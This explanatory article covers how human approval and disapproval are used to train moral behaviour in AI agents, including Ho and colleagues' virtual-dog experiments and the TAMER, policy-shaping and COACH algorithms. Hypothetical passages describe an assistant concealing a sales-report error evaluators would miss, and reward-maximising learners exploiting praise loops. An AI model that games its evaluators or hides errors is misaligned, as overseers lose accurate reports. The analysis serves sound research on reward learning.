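# Training moral behaviour with human reward and punishment, and whether agents model their evaluators

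## What is training by human reward and punishment?

In training by human reward and punishment, people approve or disapprove of what an artificial agent does, and a learning program adjusts the agent so that it does the approved acts more often and the disapproved ones less often. This approval or disapproval is called evaluative feedback. People use it to judge something the agent has already done, whereas they use instructions to tell the agent what to do and demonstrations to show it. Companies that build chat assistants use versions of the method to make the assistants helpful and inoffensive. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines should behave towards people and other machines, have considered it as a way to teach morality.

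How well human reward and punishment can train moral behaviour depends on what an agent picks up as it learns to earn approval. A child whose parents praise her for telling the truth may come to care about the truth, or she may just become very good at knowing what her parents like to hear.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as possible. Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup to the kitchen while a child builds a tower of blocks on the floor. The robot is the *agent*, and everything outside its direct control, including the room and the child, is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (where the robot is, whether the tower still stands) and the robot takes an *action*, such as moving left. The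 robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state. For a very small problem the policy can be a table with a row for every state. For larger problems it is usually a neural network, which can also produce actions in states that never came up in training. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number.

Let the reward be 5 when the cup reaches the kitchen and 0 at every other step. The agent's objective is to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards from now on. Most versions apply *discounting*, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With R₁ for the next reward, R₂ for the one after it, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is

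G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight through the tower delivers the cup on its second step, for a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Going around the tower takes four steps, for a return of 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6. The best policy under this score goes through the blocks, because the score contains no term for the tower.

A parent in the room could change this by pressing a button worth −2 when the tower falls, which happens on the robot's first step. The straight path's total would drop to −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, making the way round the better choice. The robot tries both paths, and a training algorithm shifts its policy towards the one that earned more reward, so the robot doesn't need to calculate the totals beforehand.

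### Reward that depends on a person

A program computes the delivery score from what happened, so the same delivery always earns 5. The parent's −2 depends on whether she was looking, whether she cares about the blocks, and perhaps how her day has gone. Formally very little changes, since the robot receives a number either way and the parent is part of its environment. But her attention and tastes now affect the reward, so the robot can learn about them.

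People accept the drawbacks of human reward and punishment in moral training because a fixed moral score is hard to write. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) point out that ordinary machine-learning tasks have measurable objectives and examples of correct answers, whereas moral assessments vary with the person, the moment and the context. The paper arranges existing methods along a continuum, from "top-down" rules that designers write out in full to "bottom-up" learning from what people do or prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's outputs and the rankings become the training signal, is at the bottom-up end.

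Training by human reward and punishment is attractive because people can often recognise what they cannot define. Developers have used it to make language models less toxic without a definition of toxicity that covers every possible sentence. But they then have no written principle to check the result against, and what the model learns depends on whose rankings they collected. Tennant and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which designers state a moral principle explicitly, for example inside the reward function, and the agent learns from experience how to act on it.

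### Punishment as a number

"Punishment" here means a negative reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) call a "penalty" in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. It makes the agent less likely to repeat an action in the same state, though strictly the effect depends on how the action compares with the alternatives. Designers who want a robot to leave a maze quickly often set the reward at −1 for every step before the exit. The robot still takes steps because every way out involves negative rewards. In a single choice between actions, adding 10 to every reward could remove all the negative numbers without changing the ranking of the actions. A minus sign is therefore not evidence that the agent suffers. Whether any artificial system can suffer is a separate question that needs other evidence.

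Turing (1950) took the same view when he proposed, in the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, to teach a machine by reward and punishment. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that simulates an adult's, and then educating it. This "child machine" could be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal became unlikely to recur, while events before a reward signal became more likely to recur. These definitions, he added, "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Psychologists already described animal learning in much the same terms. Edward Thorndike had proposed in 1911 that an animal comes to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for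 the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing did not expect reward and punishment to be enough. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment, so a thousand of them carry no more than about 125 characters of plain text. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the pupil to obey these orders. Today's language models are first trained on an enormous quantity of text, so a modest number of rewards and punishments can then select among behaviours the model can already produce.

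Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he thought that a very large number of solutions would probably do so. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the machine. A teacher may therefore be satisfied without knowing which solution the machine has found. Even Turing's example of obedience involves stored propositions about the teacher. The machine derives the order from "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", then starts its homework.

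### What counts as moral behaviour

Researchers have used "moral" and "ethical" for a very mixed set of behaviours. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) started from 605 search results and analysed the few dozen papers that were on the topic. The only family of test cases that researchers used much concerned the fair sharing of resources, such as food in a simple foraging game or water among several communities. Many other papers marked certain areas of a grid as forbidden. In a "public civility game", agents had to learn to take rubbish in their way to a bin instead of throwing it at one another. Two papers taught agents to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical, and at least one dealt with a patient's consent to treatment.

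Most of the papers did not state which ethical view they were putting into practice. The reviewers also doubted that some examples, such as a robot chef that learned to cook what its owner liked, had much to do with ethics. Their doubt matters for any training that relies on approval, because a person can approve of an act for reasons unrelated to morality.

Tennant and colleagues give more attention to cooperation, which they study in social dilemmas, where each party does better by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Agents that learn only from their own score in these games often learn to act selfishly, while people frequently cooperate. For language models, the usual concerns are avoiding harm and being honest, which includes not leaving someone with a false belief by staying silent.

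A single reward number can leave out moral reasons that still matter. Knoks and Slavkovik use a standard philosophical case in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, could save a drowning child. You ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to the dinner, and it helps explain why you owe your friend an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik note that a standard reward function can represent only one kind of moral reason. A reward of +1 for the rescue would not record the promise.

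### The right act and the right reason

Suppose two people each give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because it makes him look good. Both do the same good act, but according to Knoks and Slavkovik, only the donor who responds to the deaths "gets things right". They also distinguish an agent's success in collecting reward from the moral quality of what it does. The action that earns the most reward can be morally wrong.

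A designer may try to close the gap by adding a second, "moral" reward function, but the result is only as moral as that function. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with "Cake or Death", an early toy problem by Abel and colleagues. An agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, and it can ask a companion which it is. The best policy is to ask first, but in one of the two possible states killing has a reward of 3. If the reward function stands for morality, killing is the right act in that state. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) makes a related objection to moral reward signals, which is that the agent still decides solely by estimating which action will earn the most reward. It instead proposes a filter that excludes impermissible actions, using rules that the system builds up step by step from moral reasons.

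The reason for a right act matters in practice because it affects what the agent does when circumstances change. A charity can spend the vain donor's money too, but the vain donor is likely to stop giving once nobody is looking.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. They give the example of a charity volunteer who wants to impress a date. To find out why he volunteers, one can send the date to work elsewhere or lengthen the shifts, and see whether he stays. They applied the idea to a simulated world with two agents, a tall one that could pick fruit from trees and a short one that could not. The tall agent gained equally from any fruit, but the short one could digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent could help by picking a yellow fruit and dropping it. The researchers then made helping take more effort by widening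 a barren strip between the yellow fruit and the red, using some widths that the agents had not encountered in training.

Agents whose reward function included the other's welfare kept helping at higher cost than more self-interested agents did. Mao and colleagues also required that a morally motivated agent respond normally to cost when nothing moral is at stake, since otherwise it might keep helping only because it is insensitive to cost. Their agents did not differ on this criterion. The experiment therefore supports using the test to detect a difference in motivation. It does not show whether human approval could produce such a difference, because the researchers wrote the concern for others into the reward themselves.

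Haas and colleagues drew a similar distinction for language models in *Nature* in 2026. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their definition of moral performance as producing acceptable outputs, and of moral competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that measure only outputs face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Haas and colleagues argue for competence on practical grounds, calling proof of it probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" in a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which employs one co-author.

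### An assistant with an error to admit

Suppose an AI assistant writes a sales report, sends it to a manager, and then finds that it entered one figure wrongly, making the total too high. The manager has not noticed. The assistant can admit the error in its next message or conceal it, for instance by replacing the file without saying so.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation and the files so far, the action is what the assistant does next, and the policy is the language model that produces that action. An evaluator, either a person or a program, judges the exchange, and the judgement becomes the reward. The developers want to teach honesty, so they ask their evaluators to approve when the assistant admits errors and disapprove when it conceals them. After many such cases, the assistant admits its errors. It might have learned any of the following.

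- **A surface cue**, meaning an easily detected feature that went along with approval but is not what the evaluators meant to reward. Admissions tend to include an apology and a phrase such as "I made a mistake", and the assistant may have learned to produce those.
- **An evaluator model**, meaning the agent's own internal representation of what its evaluators notice, believe and want. The assistant may have learned that evaluators usually compare the total with the source data and dislike finding an error by themselves, and it admits the error because it predicts a better verdict.
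- **The intended value**, which here is honesty. The assistant corrects the figure because the manager would otherwise believe something false, whether or not anyone would ever find out.

Here, "believe" and "predict" are shorthand for what the assistant's choice depends on, which may be a mixture of things. They imply nothing about whether the assistant is conscious. Modelling the evaluator is not a fault in itself, since the assistant could hardly explain the error to the manager without some idea of what she already knew. The important question is whether the predicted verdict decides what the assistant does. In every one of these cases, an evaluator who reads a clear, accurate admission would approve of it.

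## Do people use praise and punishment as rewards or as messages?

When a two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time, his parents may give him a hug and a sweet. They might hope that he will use the toilet again to get another sweet, or that he will take the sweet as a sign that he did the right thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) turns these possibilities into two hypotheses about how people teach. One is that people use rewards and punishments as *reinforcement*, or incentives, and expect the learner to collect as much reward as it can. The other is that they use them as *communication*, or signs, and expect the learner to work out what the teacher wants.

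The reinforcement learning agents described so far maximise reward. If people mostly use praise and punishment to communicate, such an agent will misinterpret their feedback and may learn something they did not mean to teach.

### Two ways to learn from the same feedback

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares the hypotheses by modelling how two kinds of learner would respond to the same feedback. The researchers used these models, which describe the learners and not the people teaching them, to find out which kind of learner human feedback suits.

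The *reward-maximising* learner treats the teacher's feedback f as reward. In each state s, it takes the action a with the highest value, Q(s, a). This value is the discounted return, as defined earlier, from taking a now and the best actions afterwards.

The *action-signalling* learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind, written π*, which specifies the right action in each state. It starts with a probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

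P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(f | s, a, π*)

Here h is the history of actions and feedback so far, ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means multiplying together one term for each action the teacher has judged. Each term is the probability that a teacher with target π* would have given the feedback that action received. The learner then takes the action that π* most probably prescribes.

In the later experiments, feedback f ran from −1 to 1. Ho and colleagues set the term to 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) when the action matched the target and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) when it did not. For praise of 0.5, the term is 0.73 if the action was right and 0.27 if it was wrong. A learner that starts out 50% sure an action is right becomes 73% sure after one such piece of praise and 88% sure after two. Feedback of 0 makes the term 0.5 in both cases, so the learner's estimate stays the same.

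Both learners will press a lever if the teacher praises them for pressing it. They can behave differently when a task has several steps and the learner can return to a place it has already visited.

### A path with a profitable detour

Suppose a learner loses 1 each time it steps off a path and gains 2 each time it steps back on. It gains 5 for reaching the end, which finishes the exercise. A teacher could easily choose these numbers, since stepping off is wrong, stepping back on is right, and finishing is best.

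Each detour gives a reward of −1 and then +2, a net gain of 1. A reward-maximiser one step from the end can finish now for 5, make one detour first for a total of 6, or make ten for a total of 15. Without discounting or a limit on the number of steps, it always gains by making another detour, so it has no reason to finish. With a limit, it will fit in as many detours as it can and finish on the last step. Steep enough discounting can remove the problem. At γ = 0.9, one detour before finishing is worth −1 + 1.8 + 4.05 = 4.85, slightly less than the 5 for finishing at once. If γ is above about 0.91, making the detour is worth more than finishing at once.

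The action-signalling learner takes the −1 as evidence that it should not step off the path, and the 2 as evidence that it should step back on if it is off. Both conclusions match the behaviour the teacher wants, so the learner stays on the path and finishes.

Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. Ho and colleagues prove that if a teacher's feedback stays the same and contains a cycle that yields more reward than the target behaviour, a reward-maximiser will not learn the target behaviour, because it settles on whatever yields the most reward. A teacher who was thinking in terms of incentives could break the loop by giving a reward of less than 1 for returning to the path or a penalty of more than 2 for leaving it. The experiments tested whether people adjust their feedback in this way.

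### Training virtual dogs

Participants had to train a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. The map was a three-by-three grid. The dog started at the bottom left. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house at the top right, and the other four squares were garden.

In the first experiment, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible move. After each step the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up each person's feedback around a loop along the path for three steps, through the garden for two, and back to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Thirty-five people also said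 that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Only one person gave feedback in the pattern that would suit a reward-maximiser.

The results fit the communication hypothesis less neatly than this suggests. When Ho and colleagues sorted the participants by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path square, even when the dog was walking away from the house, which neither model predicts. These teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and which direction to go later. Their feedback still counts against the reinforcement hypothesis, because a reward-maximising dog could keep earning rewards just by walking back and forth. But they were not simply telling the dog whether each step was correct.

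People used biscuits and shocks in much the same way as words when Ho and colleagues tested physical and verbal feedback separately. The original scale had mixed the two, and a treat or a shock might be an incentive while "good dog" is a message. Of 80 new participants, 40 had a scale of physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 had only scolding and praise of different strengths. Feedback from 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained at least one positive reward cycle.

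A teacher might also begin with generous rewards and withdraw them as the learner improves, which would eventually remove the loops. In the 2015 paper's second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game "days". The dog's moves were preset, so it improved whatever feedback it received, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. The 2019 paper added a longer version in which 41 people saw seven straight perfect days before the loop. The loop then earned 0.19 on average, which was not reliably different from zero. So teachers did cut their rewards, but slowly, and they still rewarded correct steps on the path.

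### Whether teachers corrected their feedback

None of these dogs learned from the feedback, so nobody had yet seen a dog exploit it. In the last three experiments, with 180 participants each, the dogs did learn. Each participant spent ten days training a dog controlled by one of six learning programs, four of which maximised reward and two of which were action-signalling learners. Participants were told that a bonus depended on how well the dog did on its own afterwards, so they had a reason to notice when training went wrong.

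Ho and colleagues first confirmed that the task could be learned. They wrote simulated teachers that punished the dog for entering the garden or going backwards and gave a high reward for reaching the house by the path. All six programs learned the whole task from these teachers.

Human teachers trained all six learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to walk around on the path collecting praise. Those that planned ahead did worse overall than those that learned by habit, because they were better at finding loops that earned repeated praise. Some of the weaker reward-maximisers performed the right sequence only because they had not discovered that other behaviour earned more reward.

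The teachers did not correct their feedback when the dogs exploited it. In the first of the three experiments, they rewarded correct steps along the path no differently whether or not the dog was exploiting the rewards. The programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting praise, even received slightly more of it. The second experiment removed the random moves that might have hidden what a dog had learned. Rewards for correct steps fell somewhat over the ten days, but no faster for the dogs that maximised reward than for the others. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, which replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without walking on a white carpet.

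These results show fairly clearly that a learner does better with human feedback if it treats the feedback as a comment on each action. What the teachers intended is less clear. They could have meant praise as an incentive and designed the incentives badly, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Still, the teachers kept praising the same steps after watching their dogs turn back before the door day after day, which is easier to explain if they meant the praise to tell the dog that those steps were correct.

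The later experiments replicate the main finding in five new groups of participants, but they all used the same small map and virtual learners, and the first two experiments of the 2019 paper reuse the 2015 data. It is also unclear whether real children and dogs treat such feedback as a message. Ho and colleagues think they probably do, because people manage to teach them. They also accept that feedback can be both a reward and a message. A biscuit is a natural way to tell a dog "right" partly because dogs like biscuits, and a shock would be an odd way to tell it the same thing.

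### Punishment that costs nothing

Researchers can try to separate a punishment's message from the loss it imposes. If punishment works only as an incentive, a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender should have no effect. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, ran four experiments on what people expect. Participants expected punishments that imposed no loss to be as effective as those that did, provided that they communicated something, and in some situations preferred them. Participants readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected an offender to learn more from it when the message was easy to infer.

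These findings are about what people expect, and do not show that a costless punishment changes an offender's behaviour as much as a fine does. But they fit with other research on how people choose to punish. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) summarises this research. People often choose the punishment that best conveys their message, even when it is milder than the alternatives. They may not punish at all if the circumstances are so ambiguous that the offender would misread the punishment. People who punish report being satisfied only when the offender shows that he has understood the point.

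### Why conditioning did not explain children's morals

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain how children learn moral behaviour using the principles that had worked for rats and pigeons. On this account, children share because sharing has brought them praise, and stop hitting because hitting has brought them punishment. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes how this approach lost support. It had some successes, such as experiments in which reinforcement made children more generous, but its main difficulty was explaining what happens when the rewards stop.

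Children often keep behaving as they were taught when no one is there to praise or scold them. This differs from what psychologists call *extinction*, in which an animal that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing once no more food comes. If scolding worked the same way, a girl whose father scolds her for jumping on the bed should start again when he leaves the house. In a 1978 experiment, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away some money they had won, and two weeks later they still behaved as they had learned to. In studies of families at home, four- and five-year-olds often followed their mother's rules about toys when she was out of the room, although two- and three-year-olds did so much less.

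Children were more likely to adopt a rule as their own when feedback was mild and sparse than when they needed constant rewards and punishments to follow it. This is only an association, and children who take to rules easily may need less correction. But it is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains moral learning by reward and punishment alone. Psychologists turned to other explanations, such as learning by observation and instruction. Ho and colleagues think they gave up on feedback too quickly, and were wrong to assume that children learn from a parent's praise in the same way as from the taste of honey.

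Ho and colleagues use the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She may share to get the praise, in which case she has no reason to continue when he is away. She may instead take the praise as a hint that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, and keep sharing while she finds out. Or she may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which they call *reward update* because it changes what she finds rewarding, not just her idea of how to get it. If her father wanted her to care about sharing, only the last of these would amount to learning the intended value. For some time, all three could look the same to him.

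### What a learner has to assume about the teacher

To learn from feedback as communication, a learner must not only add up rewards but also judge whether someone meant to give feedback. When a boy breaks wind and his classmates burst out laughing, he may enjoy the laughter, but they are not advising him to do it again. Ho and colleagues point to evidence that children are sensitive to such intentions. When an adult makes it clear she is teaching, for example by making eye contact or using the child's name, children copy her more exactly and explore less on their own.

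The learner must also assume that the teacher has reasons and knows something the learner doesn't. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny knife. If he thinks she objects to where the climb was leading, he can infer that the counter and the knife are off limits too. If he only connects the scolding with whatever was nearby, he has as much reason to avoid the refrigerator. Silence is similarly ambiguous. When praise stops, a reward-maximiser has a reason to stop what it was doing, but a learner that treats praise as a message can conclude that the teacher has nothing new to say.

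To adopt a teacher's values, the learner must also judge that they are worth having. Ho and colleagues suggest that children may be inclined to trust their parents, or people who are visibly doing well. Much of their evidence for these abilities is indirect and comes from studies of imitation. For example, 18-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something often do what the adult was trying to do.

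Feedback can also depend on what the teacher thinks the learner believes. Sarin and Cushman asked 243 people to guide a partner towards one of 64 objects, using only ratings from "very bad" to "very good". The objects differed in six features, such as colour and shape, and only the target was worth much. The partner was in fact a program with preset choices. On its fourth turn it always picked an object that shared two features with the target, but which two depended on the condition. If it kept the shape, which it had got right on the two previous turns, the feedback averaged −0.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. If it kept only the colour, which it had got right once, the average was −0.93. If it dropped both and found two new correct features, the average was −1.32.

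The three choices were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points, so the teachers' verdicts reflected more than the quality of the choice. Sarin and Cushman conclude that the teachers were trying to establish common ground by confirming what the learner seemed to have understood before moving on. A simpler explanation, that people dislike seeing a learner abandon something it had right, might account for much of the pattern. Under either explanation, a learner that took "bad" as a measurement of the object would be misled, and it would do better to consider how its earlier choices looked to the teacher.

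People who receive feedback take the teacher's knowledge into account. In experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues cite, participants took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when the teacher did not know how able they were. When the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who praises modest work may not expect anything better.

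Human feedback is therefore hard to interpret without a model of the person giving it, so some learning algorithms include one. The assistant with the error in its sales report has the same difficulty. If the manager answers its admission with "Great, thanks", she may be approving of its honesty or of the quick correction, or may not have read the message properly. To learn honesty from her reply, the assistant needs to estimate what she noticed and what she cares about. It could also use that estimate to predict which errors she would never find.

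## How do learning algorithms use human approval and disapproval?

A learning algorithm uses a trainer's approval or disapproval to change what an agent does, and its designers must first decide what that feedback is evidence of. "Good" could mean that the trainer will approve again next time, that the action was the right one, or only that the agent did better than usual. Researchers built early methods on each of these interpretations and tested them on games and small robots. Companies train language models differently, by having people compare answers.

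### Predicting the trainer's signal

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people watch an agent play a game and press one key to approve of what it did or another to disapprove. The agent uses these signals to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

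Suppose the agent predicts 0.2 for an action and the trainer gives 1. The prediction was 0.8 too low, so with a step size of 0.1, the agent raises it by 0.08, to 0.28. Predictions for similar actions rise too, because the agent computes them from features that the actions share. If the trainer disapproves of an action often enough, the prediction for that action drops below the prediction for another, and the agent tries the other action instead.

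A TAMER agent does not add up future signals, so it avoids the detour that trapped the reward-maximising learners. One step from the end of the path, it compares the 5 for finishing with the −1 for stepping off, and finishes. This works only if the trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. Knox and Stone assume that she does, and that it takes her only moments. The agent would still have trouble with the teachers who praised any step onto a path square, whichever way the dog was walking, because it would predict similar signals for both directions.

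When the trainer gives no signal, the agent doesn't change its predictions, since she may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. Trainers also take time to react, so in a driving game where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread each signal over the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Human approval made agents learn Tetris quickly, but it also limited how much they could learn. Nine people trained agents to play, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The best programs that learned from the game's own score eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to get there and had learned almost nothing in the first hundred.

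The trainer doesn't have to be good at the task. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple prediction formula with a deep neural network, so the agent could learn from the pixels of an Atari bowling game. After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine trainers had produced an agent that bowled better than they did.

A TAMER agent is designed to choose actions by predicting how its human trainer will judge them. It has the simplest kind of evaluator model, which predicts the trainer's signals but does not represent what she notices or believes. If she approves of an action because she missed a concealed error, the agent learns to expect approval for concealing errors.

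### Treating approval as a noisy label

In policy shaping, the trainer labels each action "right" or "wrong", and the agent estimates the probability that the action really is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that she knows the right action but that her labels sometimes come out wrong. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let D be the number of approvals an action has received minus the number of disapprovals. Then

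P(action is right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

For a trainer who is right 80% of the time and has approved of an action twice, C = 0.8 and D = 2, so the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. After a single disapproval it is 0.2, and with no labels it is 0.5. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula always gives 0.5. The action-signalling learner of Ho and colleagues makes the same calculation, but uses the strength of the praise where this formula uses a fixed reliability.

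To combine this estimate with what it has learned from the game's own rewards, the agent can multiply the two probabilities for each action and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose its own experience gives a probability of 0.7 to going right and 0.3 to going left, and the trainer has approved of going left twice and never commented on going right. The products are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for right and 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for left, so the agent now goes left about 45% of the time instead of 30%. As the agent gains experience, its own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 and the trainer's labels matter less.

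Griffith and colleagues tested the method only with a simulated trainer. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the test with 26 people, who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. The researchers set C at 0.7. Agents that learned from people scored higher on both boards than agents that learned from a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy, averaging 462 against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on the other. The researchers had expected the human labels to be useful but worse than the simulated teacher's. The simulated teacher disapproved of every move that departed from its own strategy, including moves that would also have won, while people approved of several good ways to play. That tolerance would matter at least as much in moral training, where more than one action is often acceptable.

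The formula's weakness is that it treats every wrong label as an independent accident. It uses only the difference D between approvals and disapprovals, so 12 approvals and 10 disapprovals give the same 94% as two approvals and no disapprovals. If 22 people disagree about whether a white lie is acceptable, the agent will treat the ten disapprovals as accidental errors. Repeated mistakes are worse. An evaluator who never checks the totals in a sales report might approve of five concealed errors in a row, and with C = 0.8 the agent would be 99.9% sure that concealing them is right. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again.

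*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) applied the same formula to moral tasks by counting each action people take as a vote for that action.

### Learning from silence

Cederborg and colleagues found that their teachers gave no feedback about 30% of the time. Neither TAMER nor the original version of policy shaping learns from this silence, although it can be informative. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so no treat means "wrong". A driving instructor may speak up only when the pupil makes a mistake, in which case silence means "right".

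Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, added the trainer's habits of staying silent to the learner's model of her. Two numbers describe her strategy: μ₊, the probability that she stays silent when she thinks an action was right, and μ₋, the probability that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. If a trainer is silent after 70% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, silence is seven times as likely after a right action. A learner that was 50% sure an action was right becomes 87.5% sure when she says nothing. If it gave each of four possible actions a 25% chance of being right, silence raises the chosen one to 70%.

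Trainers also misjudge actions. With ε for the probability that she does, the probabilities of silence are

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If this trainer misjudges one action in 20, the two probabilities that she stays silent become 0.67 and 0.13, and the likelihood ratio for her silence falls from 7 to about 5.

The learner doesn't have to know the trainer's strategy in advance. Once praise and scolding have shown it the right action in a few situations, it can check how often she was silent there after right and wrong actions, and use that to interpret her silence elsewhere. Loftin and colleagues ran simulations in which a trainer praised right actions and mostly ignored wrong ones. A learner that knew her strategy identified the target behaviour in 65 steps on average. One that had to infer the strategy took 69, and one that ignored silence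 took 153. A learner that assumed the opposite strategy failed in most runs, because it interpreted her silence after mistakes as approval.

The results with people are similar but less clear. Volunteers, including members of dog-training forums, taught a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The dog learned the task completely in 50% of sessions when its program inferred the trainer's strategy, and in 23% when the program assumed a fixed one. In an earlier study with the same task, the dog succeeded in 17% and 19% of sessions with two programs that treated feedback as a numerical reward. However, only 71 of the 126 volunteers in that earlier study finished training even one dog.

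Strategies also vary from one group of people to another. The volunteers usually praised right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of their 227 training sessions. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and mainly punished in only six. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) later ran sessions with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who responded to both right and wrong actions in 446 of 519 sessions. An agent that interpreted silence in a way that suited the volunteers would therefore often have misinterpreted the paid workers' silence.

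### Praise for doing better than usual

People may praise a beginner for something they would criticise in an expert. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. On its first two runs, the dog was bad (it walked straight across them), alright (it avoided them by a long detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). On the third run, every dog took the long detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

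The step was the same in all three cases, so the verdicts must have depended on more than the step itself. They also differ from the findings of Ho and colleagues, whose teachers kept praising correct steps day after day. This may be because the detour was only second best, which gives a teacher more reason to consider what the dog usually does.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They treat a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

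A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the average return from behaving as usual from state s onward. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 6 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is close to 0 and the middle action should get feedback of about +6. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, V is close to 10 and the middle action should get about −4. Praise for the best action shrinks from about 10 to about 0 as the agent adopts it, so a trainer can gradually stop giving feedback without undoing her work.

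After each feedback signal f, COACH adjusts the policy directly, in proportion to f, without needing a model of the trainer's future signals. Positive feedback makes the action more probable in that state, negative feedback makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy settles at a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. To give exactly that feedback, the trainer would have to know the agent's policy, which in practice she has to guess from what the agent does.

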